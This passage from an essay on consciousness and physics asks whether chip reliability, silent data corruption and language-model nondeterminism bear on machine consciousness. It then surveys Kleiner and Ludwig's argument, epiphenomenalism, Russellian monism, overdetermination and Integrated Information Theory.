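An unknown influence on a wire would either be erased or be large enough to produce a wrong bit. If it raised the wire from 0 to 0.1 volts, the next few gates would remove the change. If it raised the wire to 0.6 volts, it would turn a 0 into a 1, and later gates would give the wrong bit as clean a voltage as a correct one.

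A small push could also make a voltage change slightly early or late. Chips mostly erase these timing differences too, because they store bits only at the ticks of a clock, and designers leave time for the voltages to settle before each tick. There are two exceptions. A signal from outside the chip may change exactly at a tick and leave a storage circuit balanced between 0 and 1, where a tiny push can decide the result. Some chips also contain random-number generators designed to amplify electrical noise. A mind that biased random events could act there without causing an error.

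Flipping a bit in a modern memory cell takes a charge of very roughly a femtocoulomb, or about 6,000 electrons, at somewhat less than a volt. That is several thousand electron volts of energy, whereas opening an ion channel takes about one electron volt. A chip could therefore undergo many disturbances that would matter greatly in a neuron and still compute correctly. Its reliability is strong evidence against an unknown influence on what the computer does, but weak evidence against small unknown influences on charge.

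### What causes the errors

Engineers have traced many computer errors to physical causes. In the late 1970s, Timothy May and Murray Woods at Intel found that traces of uranium and thorium in chip packaging gave off alpha particles that flipped bits in memory. Cosmic rays also flip bits, mainly through neutrons that strike silicon nuclei and release charged fragments. These cosmic-ray errors are more common on mountains and rarer deep underground, and engineers can reproduce them by placing chips in a neutron beam.

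Tests of the memory built into processors in the 2000s often gave around 1,000 bit flips per megabit per billion hours. At that rate, a processor with 100 megabits would have one flip every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. Most such memory carries extra bits that let the chip detect and correct a single flip.

Faulty processors are harder to notice because they can give wrong answers without warning. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes such faults at Google, in processing units it calls "mercurial cores". One of these encrypted data wrongly but consistently, so the same core could decrypt the data, but any other core produced nonsense. Reid's (2021) notes on the paper give the rate at both Google and Facebook as a few such cores per several thousand machines, and attribute the faults to minor manufacturing defects.

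In the same year, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files to a core that calculated the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156. It calculated $1.1^{52}$ correctly.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that defective chips escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. Meta, Google and Alibaba still find silent errors in ordinary processors and AI chips despite extensive testing, according to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

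Engineers have not found the physical cause of every fault. Google's researchers wrote in their paper that they could infer little about root causes because they had limited knowledge of the hardware and no access to the chip makers' test equipment (quoted in the forum thread *cores that dont count*). But the Google and Facebook faults stayed with particular cores, and the same programs ran correctly elsewhere. If an influence depended on how a program was organised, the errors it caused should follow the program from one healthy chip to another.

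### Do complex programs cause more errors?

A strongly emergent influence might occur only in programs that are complex enough or have the right kind of organisation. Unexplained errors would then be more common in those programs. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Existing records put a loose limit on the effect. When Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent data corruption. Training a large language model is among the most complicated uses of computers, yet it did not produce many inexplicable errors. However, the count includes only errors that interrupted training, and Meta did not compare it with the count for a simpler program on the same chips.

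A comparison would have to control for ordinary causes of errors. Demanding programs heat a chip, draw more current and read memory more often, all of which can cause errors or expose existing faults. Researchers could compare a language model with a copy whose internal numbers had been shuffled, so that it did the same amount and kind of arithmetic but produced gibberish. If the intact model caused more errors on the same chips, and differences in electrical activity did not explain the excess, the excess would be worth investigating.

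Detecting a 10 per cent increase at three standard errors would require about 1,900 errors from the shuffled program and 10 per cent more from the intact one. At one error per chip every 10,000 hours, 10,000 chips would take about 79 days to produce 1,900 errors. Large data centres could do this, although a smaller increase would take much longer to find.

### The same prompt a thousand times

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a setting called the temperature is zero, the program always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

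*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. They gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

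The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Many engineers had thought the answers varied because the parallel parts of the chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. He and his colleagues showed that repeating a large matrix multiplication on the same chip gave the same bits every time. The order of addition changed because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums. An answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. When they rewrote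 the code to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, so the million tokens in the corrected test took roughly $2\times10^{16}$ multiplications. Before the correction, rounding differences had produced 80 different answers. An unknown influence that varied between runs and changed results by similar amounts would probably have changed some answers too.

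But an influence that acted in the same way every time would also give 1,000 identical answers. To rule that out, someone has to compare the results with what the rules of arithmetic require. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* mentions one method, which adds checksums to matrix multiplication. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

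The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column totals of the answer, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50. If an influence changed one entry in the answer, the totals would no longer match.

Engineers can also copy the inputs of a single operation from a running program and repeat the operation on its own. If the organisation of the whole program altered that operation, the isolated run should give a different result.

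Neither kind of test shows whether a language model is conscious. The model's reliable arithmetic is evidence about what consciousness does to matter only if it is conscious. In that case, its consciousness does not seem to change the arithmetic.

### Kleiner and Ludwig's argument

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, use the reliability of chips to argue that, under one assumption, AI systems on present-day chips cannot be conscious. The assumption is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", which means that a system's states change over time differently with consciousness than without it. Their informal version has three premises:

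1. Verification of processors prevents or suppresses any effect that would change their computations.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes that system's computations.
3. AI systems run on processors.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

The formal version defines dynamical relevance by comparing two predictions:

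$$S\text{ is conscious in }k_M\ \Rightarrow\ k_M|_T\neq k_T$$

Here $k_M$ is the history of a system $S$ according to a theory of consciousness $M$, and $k_M|_T$ is that history described in the terms of some other scientific theory $T$, such as neuroscience or quantum physics. The history that $T$ predicts by itself is $k_T$. Verification then supplies two conditions:

$$k_F|_{\text{comp}}=k_{\text{comp}},\qquad k^*|_{\text{comp}}=k_{\text{comp}}$$

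Before engineers manufacture a chip, they check that quantum theory ($F$) predicts the computation in the specification. Afterwards, they check that the chip's actual history, $k^*$, matches the specification.

If consciousness changed a computation, it would violate the second condition, but it might change only a chip's voltages, by amounts too small to flip a bit. To rule this out, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. If such a chip were conscious, a second chip that did the same computation while following quantum theory exactly would be conscious too. But dynamical relevance implies that no conscious system follows quantum theory exactly, so neither chip can be conscious.

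Someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical details can reject that assumption. A chip might then be conscious, and its consciousness might disturb voltages that the gates restore. That consciousness would affect the chip's physics but not the computer's output.

The premise about verification is also weaker than it looks. Two 64-bit numbers can form about $3\times10^{38}$ pairs, and testing an adder on all of them at a billion pairs a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Engineers can prove mathematically that an adder's design is correct, but only by assuming that its transistors behave normally. Their tests on finished chips may not include anything with the organisation that consciousness requires. If so, passing those tests is no evidence against an influence that appears only in the right organisation, as with colliders. Restoring gates and the error records of working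 computers support the premise better than verification does.

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig answer the objection that verification is imperfect by arguing that the remaining errors are probably mostly random, whereas consciousness should have systematic effects. But some errors in mercurial cores are systematic, such as the encryption error that was the same each time. A better reply is that these errors come from the defective core, not the program.

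They also deny that their theorem rules out consciousness in every deterministic system. They think the obstacle is that engineers have forced the chip to follow a formal system that doesn't include consciousness. On a chip that computed with probabilities, consciousness could select individual outcomes but not change how often each occurred, and they doubt that this would be enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to neurons, because nobody designs and verifies them.

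### What "dynamically relevant" means

Kleiner and Ludwig's reason for assuming that consciousness is dynamically relevant comes from experiments. For example, a volunteer sees a brief image and presses a button if she was conscious of it. If her consciousness made no difference to the button press or to her brain activity, researchers could learn nothing about her experience from either. In a 2023 preprint, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig called this "a very good, if not compelling, reason" for the assumption. In the published paper, they claim only that the assumption is plausible and leave its truth to further research.

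Something can affect how a system behaves without breaking the laws of physics. Kleiner and Ludwig give the example of a heavy box in the boot of a car. A theory that ignores the load will predict the car's path wrongly, so the load is dynamically relevant with respect to that theory, but the loaded car still obeys the laws of physics. Consciousness could be relevant in the same way, as a physical process that a simple theory of the brain leaves out.

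Their proof also assumes that the theories fit together, so that translating quantum theory's prediction into the terms of neuroscience gives neuroscience's prediction. If consciousness makes a neuron depart from neuroscience's prediction, it must also make particles depart from quantum theory's. In this sense, consciousness can be dynamically relevant only if quantum theory is violated. The button press gives no reason to believe in such a violation, because it would depend on consciousness just as much if consciousness were an ordinary physical process in the brain.

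A chess program's evaluation of a position affects which move it makes, although every transistor does what its specification requires. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, an artificial system that truly has that organisation has the properties relevant to consciousness. The paper does not claim to show that consciousness depends on this organisation or that ordinary computers have it. If consciousness does depend on it, a conscious computer would not have to break its specification.

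Kleiner and Ludwig also conclude that if an AI system says it is conscious, consciousness cannot be the cause of that statement. This conclusion too depends on the stronger meaning. If consciousness were part of the computation, it could help cause the statement without changing how any gate behaves.

Anyone who accepts that physics is complete in brains must reject dynamical relevance in the stronger sense, so for them the theorem leaves open whether computers can be conscious. The theorem is a serious obstacle for dynamical strong emergentists who think digital computers can be conscious.

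### Analogue and quantum hardware

In an analogue chip, every voltage within a range means something different, so a circuit can't correct a voltage by moving it to the nearest permitted value. If an unknown influence raised a signal by 0.1 per cent at each of 100 stages, the final signal would be about 10.5 per cent too high. A digital chip would remove the same error at each stage. Neurons combine the two methods, because an impulse renews itself as it travels along the axon, while the voltages that trigger it add up in an analogue way.

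Analogue chips are therefore more open to a weak influence, but they also drift with temperature and vary from one unit to the next, which makes such an influence harder to identify. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone can think consciousness is a kind of computation and still deny that digital computers can be conscious, because the computation may have to be partly or wholly analogue. On that view, the reliability of digital chips is evidence only about machines that could not be conscious anyway.

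A quantum computer can't correct its bits by reading each one, because measuring a superposition would destroy it. Engineers instead spread one quantum bit over several and measure only whether those bits match. In the simplest code, the state is $a|000\rangle+b|111\rangle$. If the middle bit flips, it becomes $a|010\rangle+b|101\rangle$. The middle bit now differs from its neighbours in both terms, so the machine can flip it back without revealing $a$ or $b$.

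A weak push on one of these bits might add a flipped component with an amplitude of 0.1. The next check would then find a flip 1 per cent of the time. Unlike a digital chip, which erases small disturbances without a trace, the machine would record corrections at a higher rate.

Kleiner and Ludwig think their theorem might not apply to quantum computers if consciousness is connected with measurement, as it is in Chalmers and McQueen's theory. Any method of verifying a quantum computer must assume some notion of measurement, which could allow consciousness to affect the machine's behavior. If consciousness is unrelated to measurement, they expect verification to exclude its effects as it does in ordinary chips.

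## Strong emergence that changes no physical prediction

Suppose researchers ran the missing tests in awake people and found that every particle behaves as the Core Theory and the Born rule predict. Dynamical strong emergence would then be in the same position as vitalism. But physicalism would not follow, because the tests would show only how the matter in a brain moves. That matter might still produce nonphysical experiences that have no effect on it.

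### From completeness to physicalism

In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau suggests that mathematical and moral facts may likewise have no physical effects. To reach physicalism about the mind, he needs two premises besides completeness:

1. **Mental effects.** Conscious events have physical effects, as when a pain makes someone move an arm.
2. **Completeness.** Every physical effect that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
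3. **No double causes.** The physical effects of conscious events do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.

It follows that conscious events are physical. If nerve signals are enough to move the arm and the pain also moves it, then either the pain is one of the physical causes or the movement has two separate causes. The last premise rules out the second possibility.

The experiments on neurons and particles support only the completeness of physics. The belief that mental states have physical effects comes from everyday life. The case against those effects having separate physical and mental causes rests mostly on simplicity because, as Vicente notes, physics alone cannot rule out additional causes for the effects it explains.

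The main views that survive a complete physics differ over these premises:

| View | What experience is | Premise rejected | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | A physical process | None | Explaining why experience seems to be something more |
| Epiphenomenalism | A non-physical product of the brain | Mental effects | Pain never makes anyone cry out |
| Overdetermination | A non-physical second cause of behaviour | No double causes | Two sets of laws that always agree |
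| Russellian monism | The inner nature of what physics describes | None, if "physical" includes that nature | Explaining how the natures of many particles form one mind |
| Integrated Information Theory | The causal structure of a unified whole | Completeness, as a claim about causes | Systems that behave alike may differ in consciousness |

Idealism, the view that the physical world itself consists of conscious states, is also compatible with the completeness of physics. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2003) objects that idealism leaves the complicated regularities in people's experience without any simpler explanation.

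### Carroll's dilemma

Carroll argues that adding mental properties to physics either changes how matter behaves, which conflicts with well-tested laws, or leaves its behaviour unchanged. He calls the second position "passive mentalism" and argues that such properties cannot explain anything people do, including crying at a funeral, proposing marriage and arguing about consciousness.

It may seem possible to avoid the choice by placing experience between the brain and behaviour:

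$$P \to M \to B$$

In this kind of strong emergence, a physical state $P$ leads to a mental state $M$, which leads to behaviour $B$. If $P$ fixes $M$ and $M$ fixes $B$, a physicist can predict $B$ from $P$ without $M$. If the Core Theory already predicts $B$ correctly, $M$ makes no difference to the prediction.

Carroll's complaint is most serious for reports of experience. When a woman says that her tooth hurts, the state of her brain accounts for the movements of her lips and tongue. If her pain is non-physical and changes nothing, she would have said the same words without it.

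### The zombie argument in both directions

Philosophers usually use zombies, physical duplicates of people that have no experience, to argue against physicalism. They say that zombies are conceivable, and that whatever is conceivable is possible. But if consciousness were a physical process, zombies would be impossible. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, compares this to a marble statue. Nobody could reproduce the marble in exactly the same shape without reproducing the statue.

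Carroll reverses the argument, as Katalin Balog, Keith Frankish and Richard Brown had done in different forms before him:

1. A purely physical world that contains consciousness is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If purely physical consciousness is possible, the right physical processes are enough for consciousness, so zombies are impossible.
4. Therefore zombies are impossible.

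Both arguments rely on the premise that whatever is conceivable is possible. Zombies and purely physical consciousness cannot both be possible, so if both are conceivable, the premise is false. Each side therefore has to deny that the other can really conceive what it claims to. Carroll admits that neither argument is likely to persuade people who already accept the other.

He has a second argument, which Carroll sets out in his blog post on zombies and which does more damage:

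1. Imagine a P-world that contains only physical stuff, and a Ψ-world that is fundamentally conscious. Every particle moves in the same way in both.
2. Someone in the Ψ-world says, "I have conscious experiences." The sentence is a movement of matter, which the Core Theory predicts from the earlier state of the speaker's brain and surroundings.
3. The same physical state produces the same sentence in the P-world, where non-physical consciousness plays no part in explaining it.
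4. So non-physical consciousness plays no part in explaining the sentence in the Ψ-world either.
5. Such claims therefore give nobody a reason to think that they live in the Ψ-world.

Carroll thinks this shows that physicalism is better than any view that adds consciousness to the world without changing behaviour, though he does not present it as a proof of physicalism. He wants to explain the kind of consciousness that affects behaviour, as when someone notices that a stranger is watching and acts differently.

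This is hard to dispute for an outside listener, because the sentence is equally probable in both worlds and hearing it cannot change the odds between them. But people who believe in non-physical experience usually say they know their own pain by having it, not from their own reports of it, and they deny that a zombie has the same evidence.

### How an epiphenomenalist could know about pain

Epiphenomenalists accept that experience has no physical effects. The philosopher Frank Jackson defended the view in 1982, in the paper that introduced Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, and Jackson concluded that physics leaves this fact out.

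In the usual telling of Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary exclaims when she first sees red. If Jackson's epiphenomenalism was right, her new experience did not cause the exclamation. He later gave up the view, partly because he came to think that people know what seeing red is like through its effects on them.

Chalmers, who takes epiphenomenalism seriously without settling on it, explains that knowledge differently. Most beliefs are separate from what they are about, so they need a causal connection to it. A belief about a distant fire, for instance, depends on light or smoke reaching the observer. But an experience can be *part* of the belief about it, as a paint chart shows a colour by including a patch of it. When Mary thinks "red looks like *this*", the experience of red supplies the meaning of "this", so her belief needs no causal connection to the experience.

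On this account, Mary's zombie twin makes the same sounds as Mary but does not share her belief, because that belief includes an experience the twin lacks. Mary's justification comes from her experience, not from her words. So Carroll's comparison of two worlds whose inhabitants say the same sentences does not show that they have the same evidence.

This reply is coherent and shows that the argument from reports does not refute epiphenomenalism, but it does not explain why the reports are true. On this view, the brain produces the sentence "I am in pain" by itself, and a separate law of nature produces the pain. Chalmers concedes that the match between the report and the pain looks like luck, since there could be a world with the same physics but different laws for experience, where people sincerely described pain while feeling something else.

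William James raised a related objection from evolution. Burning hurts and eating is pleasant, which makes sense if pain drives animals away from harm and pleasure draws them to food. If feelings have no effects, natural selection could not have favoured animals whose feelings fit their circumstances. Mørch describes the reply that a law may link pain to whatever brain states cause avoidance. Selection would then favour those brain states, and pain would come with them. Other theories also need such a link. An interactionist, for example, has to assume that pain causes avoidance and not attraction.

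The reply works better against interactionists than against functionalists. Functionalists define pain partly as the state that makes a creature avoid damage, so on their view the fit between pain and avoidance is no coincidence. An epiphenomenalist would answer that this definition leaves out how pain feels.

Epiphenomenalism can also be distressing to accept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting does not cause his reaching, "it's the end of the world". Epiphenomenalists can agree that their view is unwelcome but deny that this is evidence against it.

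### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Physicists define an electron's mass by behavior such as resisting acceleration, and its charge by how it responds to other charges. In 1927 Bertrand Russell pointed out that describing what an electron does leaves open what it is in itself. Russellian monists propose that the inner nature of matter is experience, or something simpler that can make up experience. Goff's panpsychism is a version of this view.

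Russellian monism requires no new force and no gap in physics. It also gives experience a role in causation, because the natures that make up experience also give particles their powers. If "physical" covers everything about an electron, including its inner nature, a Russellian monist can accept all three of Papineau's premises and his conclusion. If the word covers only what physicists' equations describe, the monist will say that the equations describe the pattern of causes but not what the causes are.

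Carroll compares this to a cup on a table. An iron table and a wooden one of the same shape hold up the cup equally well. The iron does play a role in the first case, but knowing that the table is iron doesn't help explain why the cup stays up. Goff had used a similar analogy, in which the same software runs on different hardware. Carroll answers that if the hardware can change without affecting the result, it doesn't help explain the result.

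Goff and Carroll disagree less here than they seem to. In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff reports that they ended their exchange agreeing that consciousness "does ground behaviour on a panpsychist worldview". Something has to ground behaviour, even if what grounds it makes no difference to how things behave.

Carroll is right that inner natures do not help to predict or explain what people do, but Russellian monists introduce them to find a place for experience, which they think undoubtedly exists, in a world where physics describes only structure. They may also deny that Carroll's P-world is possible, because a world with only structure would be like a table with a shape but no material.

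Russellian monism does not entirely escape the problem of lucky reports. If the particles in someone's brain had had different inner natures, the person would still have said "that hurts" while feeling something else, or nothing. A Russellian monist has to rule this out or explain why people's words match the inner natures their particles happen to have.

Chalmers thinks the most serious difficulty is the combination problem, which also goes back to James. Nobody knows how the separate natures of a brain's particles could add up to one person's view of a room. Physicists know how masses and charges add, but there is no comparable theory of how experiences combine.

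Some Russellian monists try to avoid the problem by attributing experience only to large-scale brain states, without building it from the natures of particles. Chalmers argues that this fails if physics is complete, because the particles' own natures would already account for everything that happens. Experience at the larger scale would then have no effects, and the view would become epiphenomenalism. If experience does have effects at that scale, physics is not complete.

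Russellian monism counts as strong emergence only if a person's experience does not follow even from a full description of the parts, including their intrinsic natures. If the natures of the particles make up the experience, it does follow from that description, though not from what physicists say about the particles. Chalmers says that experience has no effects in the strongly emergent version.

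### Two causes for every action

A believer in overdetermination accepts both that physics is complete and that non-physical pain can move an arm. Either the nerve signals or the pain alone would have been enough to move it. Everything people consciously do would then have two sufficient causes, whereas it is a rare coincidence for a man to be shot and struck by lightning at the same moment.

Papineau objects that some mechanism would have to ensure that the physical cause is present whenever the mental one is, and he sees no plausible candidate. An overdeterminist can answer part of this objection by saying that the brain state produces the pain, which would explain why they occur together.

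It would still be surprising that the brain state and the pain always cause the same movement, since one set of laws links the brain state to a movement and another links the pain to a movement. If the laws were unrelated and each produced one of two movements, the chance of them agreeing 20 times in a row would be about one in a million ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$). Mørch reports that most philosophers find this harder to believe than epiphenomenalism. An overdeterminist could propose a law that the two causes always agree, but such a law would be complicated and would serve only to save the theory.

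Many physicalists also say that an action has both a mental and a physical cause, but their claim is more modest. Creatures with different bodies may all feel pain, so pain may not be identical to any one physical property. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau says that having both causes is not mysterious if the physical facts guarantee the mental ones. Similarly, a statue and its marble can both dent the floor without any coincidence.

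### Causal power in the whole

Supporters of Integrated Information Theory challenge the assumption that the smallest parts do the causing. Tononi and his colleagues hold that a conscious being is a set of elements that has more causal power as a whole than any overlapping set. They say that only such a whole exists in its own right, and that only what exists in this way can cause anything. On their view, a person rather than her neurons causes her decision.

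Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi gave a related argument in 2013, in which a whole can have more causal power than its parts when one measures it in bits. Imagine a system with eight states. From any of the first seven it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it never moves. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, her choices determine

$$3-\tfrac78\log_2 7\approx0.54\text{ bits}$$

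of information about what the system does next. Now call the first seven states "off" and the eighth "on". Off always leads to off, and on to on. If she sets these two equally often, her choices determine one full bit, so the coarser description scores higher.

The gain comes from how often she selects each state. She chose the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed calculation, but half the time in the coarse one. If she still chooses "on" one time in eight, the coarse description also scores 0.54 bits. The system follows the same rule under both descriptions.

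Integrated Information Theory treats neurons in a similar way. Its supporters calculate the causal power of the whole from a table of how each element responds to the others, and they do not propose that any element in a conscious system departs from that table. They therefore reject completeness only as a claim about which things are real causes, and can accept everything it implies about how particles move. Since one can in principle calculate the whole's causal structure from the table, the whole's causal power is not strongly emergent in the way a new force would be.

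In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that for any network with feedback, engineers could build a larger one without feedback that gives the same responses over a limited time. Integrated Information Theory implies that the network without feedback has no consciousness at all, even if it describes its experiences in the same words as the original. It is not a philosophical zombie, since its internal physics differs from the original's, but no test of behaviour could show whether the theory is right about it.

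### What measurement can decide

Whether an ion in a brain ever departs from known physics is an empirical question. Chalmers agrees that if experience has its own pattern of effects on matter, experiments should in principle detect it. Neuroscientists can also learn which brain states go with which experiences. Chalmers suggests that simple laws connecting experience to microscopic states would favour Russellian monism, while laws that apply only to larger structures would favour epiphenomenalism or interactionism.

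No physical measurement can show whether an experience is identical to a brain state or is a different thing linked to it by a law, since the physical events would be the same either way. For this reason, Roelofs (2021) says in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* that panpsychism is not a scientific hypothesis and does not conflict with science.

Someone who accepts all the physical evidence may still have a reason to reject physicalism. Chalmers argues that physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change, and that one can deduce only more structure and dynamics from such a description. He says that what pain feels like is neither, so one could not deduce it even from a finished physics. Better measurements of ion channels would not affect this argument, because they would only add detail about structure and dynamics.

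Physicalists can deny that the feel of pain is anything beyond structure and dynamics, or say that pain may be a brain process even if nobody could deduce this. Carroll suspects that critics of physicalism have found a "satisfaction gap" more than an explanatory gap. Physicalism is also simpler, since it needs no extra laws to connect brains with experiences. Mørch explains that dualists also prefer simpler theories, but only among those that fit the data, and they count the gap between physical knowledge and experience as data.

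The evidence for completeness can make non-dynamical strong emergence, the kind that changes no physical prediction, more probable. Suppose someone initially gives physicalism a probability of 40 per cent, dynamical strong emergence 40 per cent and non-dynamical strong emergence 20 per cent. If experiments with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a departure from physics find none, dynamical emergence falls to about 6 per cent, while physicalism rises to about 63 per cent and non-dynamical emergence to about 31 per cent. Physicalism is still twice as probable as non-dynamical emergence, and no further experiment on the motion of particles would change that ratio.
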